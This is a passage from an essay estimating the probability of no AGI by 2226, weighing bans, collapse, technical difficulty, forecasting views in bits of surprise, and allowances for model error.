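The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Blocking one product would not stop research everywhere. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and that rival systems could already reproduce the weakness that caused the alarm. Anthropic restored the models within three weeks.

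A ban on AGI would also be harder to agree on than a treaty on nuclear weapons. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* argues that anyone can explain in a sentence what a nuclear bomb does to a city, whereas the danger from superintelligence is abstract and hard to demonstrate until it is too late. Unlike nuclear weapons during the Cold War, AI is a product that companies sell for profit, and a ban would deprive people of its help with medicine, programming and research.

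Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, thinks such pessimism can go too far. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have considered or begun. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, and Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. Maas argues that we underestimate how common restraint is because unbuilt technologies leave few traces. But the Tokugawa rulers had to control only one country, and Maas himself says AI lacks many of the features that made restraint easier, such as a long development period before there is anything to sell.

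International organisations give a rough base rate for how long a ban's institutions would last. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 organisations that governments had founded since 1815. By 2015, 218 of them had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23, half of them within two decades of their founding. Yet 11 of the 24 founded before 1900 (46%) were still operating. If an organisation has a 46% chance of lasting 115 years and a constant risk of closing, it has about a 26% chance of lasting 200. A ban could fail while its organisation continued to meet, or it could outlive the organisation, since successors replaced more than a quarter of those that ceased to exist.

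A single state could undo an AI ban by leaving it, because with enough chips it could build AGI by itself. By contrast, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one member's departure rarely ends an international organisation, because the others adapt. Arms treaties are fragile in the same way as an AI ban. The US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban a class of missiles, but the treaty lapsed after the US withdrew in 2019, as The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* recounts.

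National laws often last much longer. *How long do policy changes matter* summarises a study by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff of more than 800 American state policies that voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. A century after a close vote, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. He thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them, and he found less persistence where interest stayed high. Interest in an AI ban would probably stay high, because the reward for breaking it would grow as computing became cheaper.

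The legal form of a ban would matter too. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, examined 7,966 American agreements and found that treaties, which need approval from two thirds of the Senate, last significantly longer than agreements a president can make without such a vote. This helps compare two possible bans, but it doesn't tell us whether either would last until 2226.

None of these sources gives the probability of a lasting ban. A reader could estimate it by multiplying a 10% chance that governments impose an effective worldwide ban before AGI arrives by a 20% chance that the ban then holds until 2226, which gives 2%. The 10% is a guess, and the 20% is slightly below the base rate for organisations because one defector could end the ban.

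### Money and the definition

Investors might give up on AI for decades. In 2023 Benson-Tilsen wrote in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that his median date would be later if such a slump in investment seemed more likely, but that language models already looked able to make a lot of money. His judgement has held up so far. A slump caused by stalled progress would belong with the 2.8%. An ordinary depression would be too short to matter much, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume a severe one happens only about once in 200 years.

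Permanent stagnation would have a larger effect, though research would still be far from a complete stop. If research ran at half its expected pace for two centuries, the chance of no AGI in that time would be 16%. Someone who gave this slowdown a 10% probability would raise their overall estimate of the chance of no AGI from 2.8% to 4.1%.

Nobody has published a probability that machines will do nearly everything and still fail to qualify as AGI. That probability should be very small if AGI means doing 95% of paid work, as judged by a majority vote, and larger if it means doing every cognitive task.

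### Adding the pieces

Rounding the risk from catastrophe to 1% and adding the 2% for a ban gives an illustrative 3% chance of a lasting stop. In the other 97% of cases, AGI is still missing in 2226 only if it was too hard:

*P*(no AGI by the end of 2226) = 3% + 97% × 2.8% = 5.7%

That outcome would carry 4.1 bits of surprise, about the same as four heads in a row. The 2.8% alone would have carried 5.2.

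The 3% is a floor on the total. If new evidence made AGI look so easy that the 2.8% fell a hundredfold, the total would still be just over 3%, so no proof or test score could raise the surprise above 5.1 bits. Anyone who claims ten bits of surprise about what will actually happen must think the combined chance of a lasting ban, a collapse or extinction is less than one in a thousand.

Evidence about the technology can change the floor indirectly, because a stop has to begin before AGI arrives. If the average wait for AGI were 10 years instead of 52 and the yearly risk of a stop stayed the same, the floor would fall from 3% to about 0.6%. But if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that regulation and war would become more likely as AGI approaches, the yearly risk would rise, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

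The table keeps the 3% fixed and applies it to the main views.

| View | No AGI by 2226, research undisturbed | Surprise | All things considered | Surprise | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's central calendar version | 65% | 0.6 bits | 66% | 0.6 bits | The first year of effort had a 1/300 chance of success |
| Brooks's median of 2200 | 45% | 1.1 bits | 47% | 1.1 bits | The yearly chance never rises |
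| Laplace's rule | 26% | 1.9 bits | 28% | 1.8 bits | At the start, every yearly chance of success was equally plausible |
| Missing ideas, 40 years each | 16% | 2.7 bits | 18% | 2.5 bits | Research stays slow |
| Davidson's version, updated on recent AI | 10% | 3.3 bits | 13% | 2.9 bits | The evidence is 16 times as likely if AGI comes by 2226 |
| Missing ideas, 20 years each | 2.8% | 5.2 bits | 5.7% | 4.1 bits | The chance that ten ideas are missing is only 5% |
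| Scaling view, held with 95% confidence | 1.5% | 6.1 bits | 4.5% | 4.5 bits | Present methods have only a 5% chance of falling short |
| Missing ideas, 10 years each | 0.03% | 12 bits | 3.0% | 5.0 bits | Research stays fast for two centuries |

Surprise in the last row and the 20-year row differs by almost seven bits if research is undisturbed, but by less than one bit all things considered. Two people can therefore disagree strongly about AI and still be almost equally surprised to find no AGI in 2226. LEAP's forecast already includes bans and disasters, so a reader who starts from it shouldn't add the 3%.

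### What people in 2226 should conclude

If someone in 2226 learns only that AGI still doesn't exist, the numbers in the example give a 48% chance that it was too hard to build and a 52% chance that something stopped the research. If half a percentage point of the 3% stands for extinction, the chance that AGI was too hard rises to 52%, because anyone alive to ask the question can rule extinction out.

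A 200-year delay is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks. Before the delay, the chance that ten ideas were missing was 5%. After 200 years without success, that chance would rise to 81% if the person knew research had continued undisturbed, but only to 41% if they didn't know whether anything had interrupted it. The likelihood ratio is about a sixth as large in the second case.

In practice, people would know some of the history behind the delay, and what they could conclude about the difficulty of AGI would depend on it. If thousands of well-funded laboratories had tried and failed for two centuries, people would have strong evidence that AGI is hard to build. If governments had banned AI research in 2040 and enforced the ban ever since, people would have learned almost nothing about the difficulty beyond what they knew after the first 13 years.

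### AGI within five years

The same views imply how surprising it would be if AGI arrived by the end of 2031. The table omits a lasting stop because it would make little difference over so short a period.

| View | Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 | Surprise if it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's central calendar version | 1.3% | 6.2 bits |
| Brooks's median of 2200 | 2.0% | 5.7 bits |
| Missing ideas, 40 years each | 5.9% | 4.1 bits |
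| Laplace's rule | 6.6% | 3.9 bits |
| Missing ideas, 20 years each | 11% | 3.2 bits |
| Missing ideas, 10 years each | 20% | 2.3 bits |

If each idea takes 20 years, AGI within five years is about twice as likely as no AGI for 200 years, and neither outcome would be absurd.

These figures are low partly because the mixture assumes that at least one idea is missing. Suppose a reader gives the scaling view a 20% weight and thinks that, if it is right, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. The overall chance of AGI by then rises from 11% to 19%, while the technical part of the 200-year tail falls only from 2.8% to 2.3%.

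Some people are far more confident than that. A forecaster who gives AGI a 90% chance by the end of 2031, and thinks one major idea is still missing, must expect people to find it in 2.2 years on average. If two were missing and each took that long on average, the chance would be 67%. The forecaster needs strong evidence about both the number of ideas and the pace. If 2031 ended without AGI, they should be as surprised as someone who gave a 10% chance to 200 more years without AGI and then saw that happen.

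Confidence that AGI won't arrive within five years also needs a defence. Davidson's recluse, who knows nothing about today's AI, gives a 1.3% chance that it will. Someone who says 0.1% is claiming that what we know about today's AI should cut that estimate by more than 90%. That claim is hard to support, because most recent evidence points the other way.

### Allowing for a mistaken model

All these numbers depend on models that could be wrong. A forecaster can allow for this by giving some weight, *e*, to the possibility that the model is no good, and choosing a *fallback*, the probability they would use if they had to abandon it:

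*P* = (1 − *e*) × model's answer + *e* × fallback

Suppose the model's answer is 2.8% and the fallback is the recluse's 65%. Giving the fallback a 5% weight raises the technical tail to 5.9%, a 10% weight raises it to 9%, and a 20% weight raises it to 15%. Above a weight of about 4%, more than half the answer comes from the fallback, so the forecaster should defend the fallback as carefully as the model. The 65% is an extreme choice because it discards everything people have learned about AI. If the fallback is instead the updated figure of 10%, a 10% weight raises the tail only to 3.6%.

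Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 shows why a forecast should allow for its framework being wrong. They have good credentials as forecasters. Sanders, for example, finished 15th among some 10,000 people who signed up for a technology forecasting tournament. They also wrote that it is prudent to avoid high confidence in any scenario, and that their own result had surprised them. If they had assumed a 10% chance that their framework was wrong, and used 25% for that case, near the middle of the contest judges' range, their estimate would have been 2.9%, about seven times as high.

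Forecasting skill protects only somewhat against this kind of error, because forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about the 2022 tournament, found limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to long-range questions or to AI. Very small probabilities are especially unreliable. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. Specialists' answers would probably vary less with the format, but a forecaster who writes 0.01% may mean little more than "very unlikely".

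Models also leave things out. Samotsvety's forecasters tried to list everything that could go badly wrong in the world, and still gave one of their highest probabilities to causes that weren't on the list. Forecasters could also miss reasons for a long delay, or ways AGI could arrive early. In 2023, Benson-Tilsen raised his estimate of the chance that AGI would arrive in the following 10 to 15 years because his model might be wrong.

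An allowance is too large when it overrides evidence that the forecaster still trusts. Someone who gives 50% weight to the recluse's 65% gets a tail of 34% and has little use left for the model. The fallback should also give probabilities for all the dates, so that raising the probability of one outcome lowers that of another. With the recluse's forecast as the fallback, a 10% allowance raises the technical tail to 9% and lowers the chance of AGI within five years from 11% to 10%.

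A weight of 5% to 10% is reasonable for a model as simple as the mixture, which has a handful of invented weights and one uncertain pace. With a weight of 5%, the recluse as the fallback, and the 3% chance of a lasting stop included, the chance of 200 more years without AGI is 8.7%, or 3.5 bits of surprise.
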